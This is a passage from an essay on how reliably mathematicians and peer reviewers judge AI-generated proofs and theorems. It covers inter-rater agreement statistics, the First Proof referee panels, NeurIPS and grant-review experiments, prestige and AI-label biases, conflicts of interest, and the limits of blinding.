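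The intraclass correlation, calculated from the scores themselves, is the share of the variation in single scores that comes from differences between the results, so it gives the reliability of one judge. With two judges, half the squared difference between their scores for a result estimates the variance of one judge's error. This averages 2.67 over the six results. The variance of the six average scores is 4. Averaging two judges' scores halves the error variance, so 1.33 of that 4 is error and the other 2.67 comes from real differences between the results. The intraclass correlation is therefore 2.67/(2.67 + 2.67) = 0.5.

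The same twelve scores give a kappa of 0.33 and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, so comparing one study's kappa with another's intraclass correlation would be a mistake.

Both measures also depend on which works are being judged. If A, E and F are removed from the table, Judge 1 ranks the remaining three C, B, D, while Judge 2 ranks them B, D, C. The estimated intraclass correlation falls below zero, which statisticians treat as no detectable reliability, although neither judge has changed a score. Judges agree much more when a batch contains both excellent and terrible work than when somebody has screened out the terrible work, as most organisers would want to do with AI-generated theorems.

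Neither measure detects mistakes that the judges share. If every judge overrates results from a fashionable field, they will agree more, and the intraclass correlation will go up.

### First Proof's referees

The second batch of First Proof is the best evidence on how far mathematicians agree about AI-generated proofs, since at least two referees graded each of its 39 solutions. The editors' summaries in Abouzaid and colleagues' report give every referee's grade for 22 solutions. The referees were unanimous on 21 of these. The exception was ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1, which one referee considered essentially flawless and the other returned for minor revisions. For these 22 solutions, a version of kappa that allows for more than two judges is about 0.93.

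That figure is probably too high, because an editor summarising three reports is more likely to mention unanimous agreement than to list three different grades. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) provides further evidence. It describes a test for automatic proof checkers, built from second-batch solutions on which the referees agreed. The test excludes one error-ridden system, evidently Momus, and uses 16 solutions from the other three. The referees unanimously rated 3 of these essentially flawless and unanimously found major faults in the other 13. First Proof's editors failed exactly 13 solutions from those three systems, so it seems that no referee had wanted to pass any of them. The editors also rated five of the three systems' solutions essentially flawless, so at least one referee must have dissented on each of two of the five.

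Together, the two sources show that the referees gave identical grades to at least 23 of the 39 solutions. They differed on at least three, and on a fourth, ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 8, they debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. Depending on the grades for the other 12, the referees fully agreed on between 59% and 90% of the solutions. If they had graded at random in the proportions of the final verdicts, they would have agreed about 35% of the time. Kappa for the whole batch is therefore between about 0.36 and 0.84. This calculation slightly underestimates agreement because it counts any split among three referees as complete disagreement. The individual reports that First Proof published would give the exact value.

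The referees were unanimous on the coarser question of pass or fail for at least 28 solutions, and no summary describes one referee passing a solution that another failed.

The referees' agreement is impressive, but it concerns correctness, which is easier to judge than significance. They had a human solution to consult and could ask each other questions. Many of the failures were also obvious. In both Problem 1 and Problem 8, Momus tried to prove false statements, which no specialist would accept. Since the referees didn't grade significance, their reports can't show whether they would have agreed about it.

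First Proof changed its scoring for the third batch in a way that can hide disagreement. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the headline results are now averages, though referees again worked double blind and their individual reports are public. Two referees' correctness scores of 1 and 0 would average 0.5, exactly the pass mark, as would two scores of 0.5.

### Disagreement among mathematicians

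Judges agree less about correctness when nobody has told them how strict to be. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, Keith Weber and Lara Alcock asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The argument derived the integral of 1/x by taking a limit of the formula for other powers of x. About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted it and the rest rejected it. At those proportions, two respondents picked at random would agree only about 62% of the time.

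Applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. They seem to have thought a proof at that level could leave the gap to the reader, rather than simply having overlooked it. First Proof's organisers addressed this problem by telling referees to ask whether they would trust a competent colleague to repair a gap without checking the repair. This rule gives all referees the same threshold, which probably accounts for some of the panel's agreement.

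Inglis and Andrew Aberdein have studied judgements that come closer to significance. For *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), they asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. They then used factor analysis, which groups adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together, and found four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Profound" fell under aesthetics, with "ingenious" and "striking", while "practical" and "applicable" fell under utility. Ratings of beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated, contrary to a long tradition of linking the two.

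Judging by this study, depth in Hardy's sense and a theorem's usefulness to other people apparently vary separately in mathematicians' minds, at least when they describe proofs. Two judges who weight the two differently would disagree about a single grade for significance even if they saw the same qualities in the work.

*Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016), also by Inglis and Aberdein, suggests that organisers couldn't resolve these disagreements just by asking for a separate score on each dimension and combining the scores with agreed weights. More than a hundred mathematicians rated the same proof on all four dimensions. The proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection that Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler had chosen for elegance. The mathematicians disagreed widely on every dimension, including aesthetics and precision, so judges can differ over how much of a quality a proof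 has even when they use the same word for it.

The organiser of a panel most wants to know how much of the variation in significance scores comes from differences between the works, and neither study measured this. Both concern proofs, while significance also attaches to theorems, and the second used only one proof, so it couldn't compare scores across works. The published studies of mathematicians' judgements don't seem to include an intraclass correlation, which would measure this share, for the significance of research results.

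### Peer review in other fields

Other disciplines have measured many times how far reviewers agree. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (2010), Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel pooled 48 studies of journal peer review, covering 19,443 manuscripts. They found a mean intraclass correlation of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. Studies with more manuscripts tended to report lower agreement, so small studies may have overstated it.

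Those figures come from reviewers who happened to be assigned the same manuscript. A more direct test is to send the same paper through the whole process twice. Researchers can rarely do this because reputable conferences forbid authors to submit a paper to two venues at once (Frachtenberg and Koster, 2020, *A survey of accepted authors in computer systems conferences*). Conference organisers can get round the rule by running two committees themselves, as Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence did in 2014 when they chaired the programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The two committees independently reviewed the same 166 papers. Both accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43.

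The two committees agreed on 74% of papers. Each rejected about three-quarters of them, and two committees rejecting papers at random at that rate would have agreed on 61%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Alina Beygelzimer and her fellow programme chairs reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the review had been rerun. They also concluded that a more selective conference would have been more arbitrary. This is a problem for the top grades of any scale, where people most want certainty, because a handful of "breakthroughs" picked from hundreds of results is a very selective list.

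Reviewers agree even less when the works are all of similar quality. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications for medical research funding and found essentially no agreement on the scores. Most of the applications had already won funding, so the set resembles the table of six results with A, E and F removed. Agreement may also have been harder because grant reviewers, like judges of significance, have to estimate what a piece of work will lead to.

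### How many judges are enough

Averaging several judges helps because their individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts the reliability of an average of k judges from the reliability ρ of one:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If one judge has a reliability of 0.34, three judges have 3 × 0.34/(1 + 2 × 0.34) = 1.02/1.68, or about 0.61. To find how many judges a target requires, solve the formula for k:

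k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R)).

A target of 0.8 gives (0.8 × 0.66)/(0.34 × 0.2), about 7.8, so a panel needs eight judges for each result.

| Reliability of one judge | Reliability of three | Judges needed for 0.8 | Judges needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.34 | 0.61 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 4 | 9 |

These reliabilities are easier to picture as the chance that a panel would put two randomly chosen results in the same order as a huge panel of similar experts would. If the scores follow bell curves, a single judge with a reliability of 0.34 would agree with the huge panel about 70% of the time, three such judges 78% and eight 85%. Using eight judges instead of one takes eight times as many reviews to gain 15 percentage points, but that may well be worthwhile when the ranking decides a prize or shapes a new model's training.

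The value of 0.34 comes from other fields, and the true figure for mathematics could be higher or lower. Mathematicians share a clearer idea of a valid argument than most scientists do, which should increase agreement wherever the grade depends partly on correctness. But some of the agreement among journal reviewers in other fields comes from easy cases, such as botched experiments and bad statistics. Judges of significance no longer have such cases once a proof assistant has confirmed that every theorem in a batch is correct. An organiser could estimate the figure for mathematics with a small study, by having five mathematicians in one field rate the same thirty results and calculating the intraclass correlation.

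The formula also assumes that the judges err independently. If their errors correlate, as the opinions of public commentators probably do, enlarging the panel will make its ranking more consistent without making it much more accurate.

### Whether first verdicts hold

Judges can agree and still be wrong, so checking their verdicts means going back to the works years later. Cortes and Lawrence did this for the 2014 conference in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They estimated that about half of the variation in review scores came from the reviewers rather than the papers. They then compared the scores with the citations each submission received over the following seven years. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying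 poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

A narrow range again partly explains this, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Citations also reward fashionable topics and well-known authors. But whatever the cause, a person who wants to know which of 400 good papers will matter faces the same narrow range.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 79 experts in language processing judge written research proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which later models have long surpassed. The experts gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, but they often disagreed with each other. When the researchers used half of the reviewers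 to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the classification about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), recruited 43 researchers, each to carry out one randomly assigned idea from an AI or a human. They spent more than 100 hours each and wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and excitement. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The first reviewers had apparently rewarded proposals that sounded original, and only the experiments revealed their weaknesses.

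There are good reasons not to apply this directly to theorems. A machine learning proposal may not work, and most of the risk lies in the experiment, whereas a proved theorem is already known to be true. Machine learning also moves fast enough for seven years of citations to be informative, but a theorem may not have an important use for decades. The comparison fits better when an AI proposes a conjecture or a definition, since its value then depends on work that nobody has done yet. It also fits when experts judge a theorem by its expected consequences, such as whether its method will transform a field, because these remain uncertain even after the proof is complete.

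Mathematics has its own cases of early verdicts that didn't last. In 1831 Siméon Denis Poisson reported to the Paris Academy of Sciences that Galois's memoir on equations was neither clear nor developed enough for him to judge its rigour. The Academy declined to publish it. Joseph Liouville published it in 1846, and it changed algebra. But people remember this case because the verdict was so wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the obscure memoirs that the Academy was right to turn down, so the case can't be used to estimate how often referees err.

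Some verdicts on AI results may be overturned because the proof turns out to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that within days of OpenAI's October release, the company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen. OSVerify, an automatic checker that Liu describes as one of "our" systems, found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints listed in one comparison. Liu has a stake in that finding, and a mistake doesn't always invalidate a proof. Still, praise given in the first week was often for theorems that nobody had yet confirmed.

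### A standard that moves

A result can also lose standing without anyone finding a fault in it. Liu writes that work that machines can easily do "will eventually lose its value", and suspects that most mathematicians would agree. If so, grades from early and late 2026 may reflect different standards, even if the same people gave them.

Expert verdicts on AI solutions to the Erdős problems already seem to be changing. In January Tao called the solution of problem 728 a milestone. By November Liu was listing it among the results that people generally regard as low-hanging fruit, and described the problem as minor and the methods as known. The two assessments don't strictly conflict, since Tao was praising what an AI had managed to do, but a reader who took "milestone" as a judgement of the theorem would now have to revise that judgement.

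The standard for the machines has also moved. Liu credits January's batch of Erdős proofs to GPT-5.2 Pro. In October, the reviewers of First Proof's third batch criticized the open-weight system Humanize as generally less capable than that same model, which First Proof calls the leading model of December 2025. Correct proofs were also getting cheaper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's run in June cost $117 and produced five passing solutions, or about $23 each. GPT-6 Astra's run in October cost $36 and produced seven, or about $5 each. The comparison is rough because the batches differed, but a judge who knows that a proof of a research lemma costs about $5 may find it hard to be impressed by the next one.

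When a result becomes easier for machines to prove, it doesn't lose every kind of significance equally. Liu notes that days after OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Liu reports that many mathematicians still think OpenAI's result worthy of a top journal because of its method, and other people's papers have since built on it. This suggests that its reputation didn't rest only on being hard for machines. Credit for difficulty probably fades first, while a theorem's consequences remain useful however easy it is to prove.

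A result's standing can also fall because a better one arrives. On 8 October, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began collecting mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's release, explicitly as a snapshot of the community's gut feeling that day. Tim Santens wrote that the quasi-Riemann theorem had seemed "complete science fiction". That was a reasonable judgement in October, and someone who called the theorem a mere corollary in November, after Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, was also right. A table that listed both judgements without dates would make it look as if the experts disagreed.

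Changes in the grading rules add to the problem. In First Proof's second batch, honest partial progress and an invented theorem both received a "reject". Jiang and colleagues explain that in the third batch, an acknowledged partial result scores zero for correctness, while an incorrect solution can score below zero. They advise against pooling the two batches into a single success rate. Pooling ratings of significance calls for even more caution, because reviewers could apply a different standard even if the form stayed the same.

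A panel could partly correct for changes in judges' standards by mixing previously rated results into each new batch, much as examiners repeat old questions to compare school tests from different years. Suppose that judges in 2026 give a set of results an average of 6 out of 10, and that judges in 2027 give a new set 5.5. If the 2027 judges also rate the old set, without seeing the earlier scores, and give it 4.5, their scale is about 1.5 points harsher. On the 2026 scale, the new set would have scored about 7, above the old set's 6 despite the lower raw score.

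The correction assumes that the change affects all results equally, which is doubtful when machines have become much better at combinatorics, say, than at topology. It also can't separate a drop in scores caused by stricter judges from one caused by results coming to matter less. On Hardy's view of significance, a fall from 6 to 4.5 mostly reflects a change in the judges, and the organisers should correct for it. If significance depends on what mathematicians do with a theorem, some of that fall is real, and correcting for that part would make the theorem look more significant than it now is.

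## Biases in judging, and what blinding removes

To find a bias that most judges share, researchers give similar judges the same work with different information about its origin and see whether the scores differ. Checking whether judges agree doesn't reveal such a bias. The usual remedy is blinding, which hides from the judge who or what produced the work. In single-blind review, reviewers know the authors' names but authors don't know the reviewers', while double-blind review hides both.

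### Famous names

The best-known experiment, reported in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017), took place at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The experimenters randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and showed authors' names and affiliations to only one. Two reviewers from each group assessed every paper. Seeing the names and affiliations multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. If a blinded reviewer has a 25% chance of recommending a paper (odds of 1 to 3), a multiplier of 2.10 raises that chance to about 41%.

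The effect of a company's name is especially relevant to AI mathematics, because a judge who learns that a theorem came from a machine usually also learns that it came from a famous company.

In the WSDM experiment, reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to read, and those who could see names made 22% fewer bids and favoured papers from top institutions. This weakens the experiment, because the two groups of reviewers assigned to a paper differed in their interests as well as in whether they could see the names. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, notes that other researchers have also raised concerns about the design.

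*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided the bidding problem. The study used a finance paper by two of its authors: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and those who accepted received a manuscript showing only Inoua's name, only Smith's or neither.

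| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Showing reviewers Smith's name instead of no name multiplied the odds of avoiding rejection by about 3.2, roughly twice the WSDM figure for a famous author. The study used one paper and an extremely famous economist, so the effect would probably be smaller for most authors. Huber and colleagues think reviewers extrapolated from Smith's reputation to the paper, which psychologists call a halo effect. Reviewers who saw his name also rated the information as newer and the subject as more worthy of investigation. A reviewer who is unsure of an argument might sensibly trust an experienced author more, but it is harder to see why the author's name should make the subject more worthwhile.

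Other studies have found less bias. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment by Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to blinded or unblinded review. Blinding made little difference to authors at the top and bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers could see their names. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports that country and institution had little effect on judgements of abstracts. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are few and can reach incompatible conclusions.

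Knowing who wrote an argument can bias how mathematicians judge it. In three experiments with students and research-active mathematicians, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, found that both groups were sometimes more persuaded by an argument when it carried an expert's name. In their model of the results, the name matters only when the reader is already uncertain about the argument. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the supposed author was a colleague or an undergraduate. These findings contrast with the received view, described by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, that mathematicians become certain of a claim through deduction and not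 through authority.

If the model is right, a proof assistant should remove most of the influence of famous names on judgements of correctness. It would remove much less of their influence on judgements of significance, which are nearly always somewhat uncertain.

Some theoretical computer scientists want to know authors' names because a good track record gives them more confidence in a proof that is hard to check. As a compromise, the field's ITCS conference in 2023 had reviewers submit a review without seeing the names, then showed them the names and let them revise it. Shah analysed 451 of these reviews and found that the overall score changed in 7.1% of them, with no significant tendency to favour authors at higher-ranked institutions. Reviewers may dislike changing a score they have already given, which is a reason to have them give one before they see the names.

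Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that blinding reduced prestige bias less than one would hope and made reviewers disagree more. The added disagreement may not be a defect, since removing prestige as a shared cue exposes disagreement that already existed.

Blinding does not make a ranking precise. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that single-blind reviewers, who could see authors' names, favoured more senior co-authors. It also found that reviews with and without names shared only 40% of their top-rated submissions. Part of that difference was noise, which blinding does not remove.

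### The AI label

No published experiment appears to have asked mathematicians to judge the same theorem or proof with and without being told that an AI produced it. First Proof can't provide this comparison, because its referees knew that every solution they graded came from an AI.

*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) includes a first-hand account by one of the two, who gave a journal a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician in September 2026. While reading, he came to suspect that an AI had generated all of it. The submission disclosed some AI help, but too vaguely to settle the question. He had no objection to AI in research and no particular doubts about the paper's correctness, yet he felt instinctively that it should meet different standards from one written without AI a year earlier.

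The clearest measurement of a penalty for AI authorship comes from a literary study, *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), in which 556 people compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. The labels produced a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards whatever people believed a human had written. Thirteen AI models given the same task showed a bias of 34.3 points, so replacing human judges with models would not remove the problem.

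How people judge prose may not predict how they judge theorems. A study closer to research, *The Great AI Witch Hunt* (2024) by Hilda Hadan and colleagues, gave short pieces of research writing, some of them revised by an AI, to 17 reviewers in human–computer interaction. The reviewers had trouble telling which pieces the AI had revised, and their judgements stayed fairly consistent. With so few reviewers, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

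The opposite bias, in favor of AI work, is also possible. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice on numerical estimates when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, so expert mathematicians may not share this bias.

Judges can also be awed that an AI produced the result at all. Litt's remark that the unit distance disproof was exciting in itself implies that earlier AI results had been exciting mainly because an AI had produced them. That excitement is reasonable, but it is about AI rather than the mathematics, and a judge who must give a single grade may let it raise the score of an ordinary theorem.

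Some judges may score a result lower because it is labeled as AI-generated, while others may score it higher because they are impressed that an AI produced it. If half the judges subtract a point and the other half add one, the mean doesn't change, although every score is off by a point. An experiment on the label should therefore also check whether it makes the scores more spread out.

A judge who knows that an AI wrote a paper can try to imagine that a person wrote it, as Gowers did in his remark about the unit distance paper and the *Annals*. Nobody seems to have tested whether mathematicians can ignore an AI label in this way, and the reviewers who saw Smith's name presumably thought they were judging only the paper.

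### Judges with something at stake

In First Proof's second batch, the UCLA harness solved Problem 2 by closely following Richard Schwartz's paper on Möbius bands, even using the same labels T, B, D and H. The solution cited two older works on the subject but not Schwartz's paper. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a referee "whose identity can be deduced from the review" wrote of the omission that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The referee was evidently Schwartz, who had also set the problem.

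The complaint was fair, since the organisers say that a human who had submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism. But Schwartz had a reason to mark the answer down, because it copied his work without credit, and also a reason to think it important, because he had posed the question. First Proof set a minimum grade for correct solutions, which kept the missing citation from changing the verdict. A panel grading significance would need some other safeguard, because it has no fact comparable to correctness on which to base a minimum grade.

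Hiding authors' names doesn't remove the bias of judges with a stake in the work, since people recognise their own ideas. Choosing judges with no connection to the work often excludes the people who know most about it. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) presents AI-generated proofs for five problems about Banach spaces, which are vector spaces, often infinite-dimensional, with a well-behaved notion of length. Much of the background on why four of the problems matter comes from the two mathematicians who proposed them, Tomasz Kania and Kevin Beanland. One of Beanland's problems goes back to a paper he co-wrote in 2008, and he later posted the question online. Few people could explain its history better, but he is unlikely to call it unimportant. The paper identifies who supplied each comment, so readers can allow for this.

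Evidence from medical research funding suggests that reviewers' expertise is hard to separate from their stake in the outcome. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed about projects in their own area and more biased towards them. On balance, the extra knowledge improved decisions slightly more than the bias harmed them. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, found that reviewers at a medical school instead gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The direction of the bias may depend on whether reviewers see a proposal as support for their field or as competition, or on how easily they spot its faults.

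*The present and future of peer review* reports that reviewers judge work more favorably when they share an author's gender, country or scientific lineage, and warns that small biases can accumulate into large disparities. Lineage could still affect judgments of AI-generated theorems if judges favor proofs that use the methods of their own school.

A sensible compromise would be for the problem's proposer to explain the background in writing and leave the scoring to people in the same or a neighbouring field who have no paper of their own at stake.

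### Money and access

Judges may also depend on the companies whose results they assess, even if they aren't paid. A mathematician who wants access to a company's unreleased model, or hopes to work there later, has a reason to judge its theorems generously.

Evidence that financial interests affect research comes mainly from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed drug and device studies and found that those with industry sponsors reported favourable results about 1.27 times as often as the others. That figure concerns people who run and write up studies, not people who judge them, and some of the difference may arise because sponsors choose to fund more promising products.

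First Proof has rules against conflicts of interest. For the first batch, *First Proof* (2026) states that no author worked for or consulted with an AI company during the project, or would do so while contributing to it. Everyone who contributed a problem to the second batch made a similar commitment for March to September 2026. The organisers did accept unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. They spend this money on creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, and pay none of it to the editorial board or the directors.

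The referees benefit from the companies' money, although the editors don't. Blinding makes this less worrying, because a referee reading a solution by "Ocelot" can't tell which company a favorable report would help. The animal names also hid individual prestige. The UCLA harness came from a team whose principal investigators include Terence Tao, and a referee who knew that might have read its solutions differently.

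The editors could see which system had produced each solution when they assigned referees and reached verdicts, but they published the reports, so anyone who suspects favouritism can compare the verdicts with the referees' recommendations. Referees could still have been lenient towards AI systems in general to please the donors, but about half of the solutions were rejected, so there is little sign of this.

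In November 2024, Epoch AI released its original FrontierMath benchmark, a set of hard problems written by mathematicians. It didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. In January 2025, a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors hadn't known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, replied that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for independent testing, and that a verbal agreement barred it from training on them.

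A program checks answers to those problems, so OpenAI's funding couldn't make the grading more lenient. People objected that contributors had not agreed to work for OpenAI, and that the public had to trust a score from a company that could see the questions. A panel judging significance would be more vulnerable to a sponsor's influence, because the sponsor could affect both the judges and which results they see. Disclosing sponsorship before anyone agrees to take part is easy and would have prevented much of the dispute.

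### What a judge can still recognise

Hiding that an AI wrote a solution is much harder than hiding which AI did. The referees' reports on First Proof's second batch describe many traces that could give a machine away:

- Solutions often worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". One paused to explain that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.
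- They cited papers that don't contain the claimed result, and left out papers that any specialist would mention.
- None of the solutions to Problems 2 and 7 included a figure, although mathematicians in those areas would expect one.
- Some of the wording was odd. One solution said that something "structurally mandates" an inequality, and another used "strictly" and "mathematically identical" in unnatural places.
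- One solution introduced the word "admissible", used it throughout and never defined it.

None of these is conclusive, since people also skip hard steps and forget to define terms. AI solutions can also read like human ones. One referee called ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 7 "the closest facsimile to one that might be written by an actual mathematician", and the referees of Problem 1 thought ChatGPT's exposition was perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution's.

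People can be confidently wrong about whether a program wrote a proof. In 2013, Gowers and Mohan Ganesalingam asked readers of Gowers's blog to tell a computer program's write-ups of simple proofs from those of two human writers. Usually about half the voters identified the program, compared with the third expected from guessing, but only half of those were confident. Some voters were sure that a human's write-up was the program's. Judges who wrongly suspect a human author of using AI could apply the AI penalty to that person's work.

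Rewording an AI-generated proof may not hide its origin. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof relies on. Independent AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs, and the pattern persisted across models and prompts. The gap was more likely to appear where proofs were more complex. Rewording can't remove this pattern, because changing which lemmas a proof uses means writing a different proof. But finding the pattern took a statistical comparison of many proofs, so a referee who reads one paper might never notice it.

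Reviewers cannot be blinded to the origin of a famous result. Every number theorist knows where the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis came from, for example. Blinding can work only for theorems that nobody has announced or that are too minor to have attracted attention.

### A fair comparison and its price

A direct test would mix human and AI results, all rewritten in one style. For example, organisers could collect 20 unpublished theorems by people and 20 by AI systems, all from one field. Editors would rewrite all 40 papers with the same level of detail, citation conventions and introduction length. They would have to rewrite the human papers too, because otherwise the editing would reveal which papers came from AI. Mathematicians would then rate the papers for significance or compare them in pairs.

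Afterwards, each judge guesses where each paper came from. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked. If they are better, the blinding may have failed, but judges may also have guessed "human" for the papers that seemed good. Asking judges for their reasons would help to separate those who noticed a telltale phrase from those who assumed that good work must be human.

First Proof gives a rough idea of how long the rewriting would take. A referee of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10 thought an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it and fix its problems. At two to five working days each, 40 papers would take 80 to 200 working days. That solution had serious gaps, so sound papers should take less time, but the editor would still have to understand each proof. A language model could do the rewriting cheaply, though it might introduce errors and would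 leave its own traces on the human papers.

Rewriting can also change what the judges are rating. A paper's introduction usually explains why the theorem matters, and a good explanation is part of the author's contribution. If an editor writes a persuasive introduction for a theorem that an AI produced without one, the judges are partly rating the editor. Removing the motivation from every paper avoids this, but then the judges can't credit human authors for their explanations.

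Measuring only the effect of the label would take fewer resources. Organisers could copy Huber and colleagues' method, using a paper that a mathematician and an AI produced together. Some judges would see only the mathematician's name, some would see only that an AI had contributed, and the rest would see neither. Like the WSDM organisers, who promised not to lie to any participant, the organisers would withhold information but not invent any, and they should tell the judges everything afterwards.

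The number of judges depends on the size of the effect. If a share p of judges would reject the paper under one label and a share q under another, the usual estimate of the number needed for each version is

n = 7.84 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)².

Detecting an effect as large as that of Smith's name, from 48% to 23%, with 80% probability at the conventional 5% level takes about 54 judges per version. A difference of 14 points, such as 50% against 36%, takes about 190. First Proof had 30 referees for ten different fields, so the organisers of such a test would have to pick a theorem that several hundred mathematicians could understand without special training. The findings might not apply to more specialised results.

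### Whether provenance is a bias at all

Blinding makes sense only if a judge should ignore who or what produced a theorem and how. Some mathematicians think this information is part of what they are judging.

Hadari and Koberda ask the reader to imagine two identical papers, one written by a person without AI and one generated entirely by AI. Anyone can use the theorems and proofs in either paper in the same way, and this is the argument for judging a theorem on its merits alone. Acuaviva and Acuaviva similarly consider their AI-generated proofs meaningful contributions in their own right, but they also think readers should know exactly how the proofs arose.

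The opposing view is that a paper no longer shows what it used to about its author. Weinreich argues that mathematicians use the products of mathematics to measure the practice behind them. In his view, this measurement fails when a machine supplies the product, and people can no longer make value judgements about pieces of mathematics. He predicts that the best mathematicians will have to avoid AI to keep proving their worth to each other. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) accepts that a formal certificate settles whether a statement is true, but holds that the community's acceptance decides "whether it is yet mathematics".

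Weinreich's argument is strong for judging people but weaker for judging theorems. A hiring committee needs to know what the candidate understood and did, and identical papers can be very different evidence of that. But the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was useful to mathematicians whatever it showed about anyone's ability.

Knowing whether a paper came from a person or an AI also doesn't reliably show whether anyone understood the mathematics. Hadari and Koberda point out that a person can write a paper by mechanical calculation, with little thought about what it means, while another can study an AI-generated result deeply and explain it well. In their view, readers can no longer presume, as they used to, that someone engaged with the mathematics when a result comes from an AI, though its origin doesn't prove that nobody did. Liu likewise counts people who understand an AI's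 solution and explain it to others as contributors to human understanding, alongside those who build the tools and those who use them.

A judge who holds Hardy's view of significance should want a theorem's provenance hidden, since its ideas are the same whoever found them. A judge whose view is closer to Thurston's has some reason to ask about provenance, because a theorem is more likely to influence other people's work if somebody can give talks about it and answer questions. But organisers could tell the judge directly whether such a person exists, which is more informative than labelling the theorem "AI". AGMAI's advice on releasing results already depends on whether there is such a person.

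Later events could in principle show whether the label deserves any weight beyond this. If human and AI results with the same blind score turned out to be equally useful ten years later, judges who had marked the AI results down would have been biased. If the human results proved more useful, the label would have carried information. But mathematicians who distrust AI results will build on them less, which would make those results less useful whether or not the distrust was justified.

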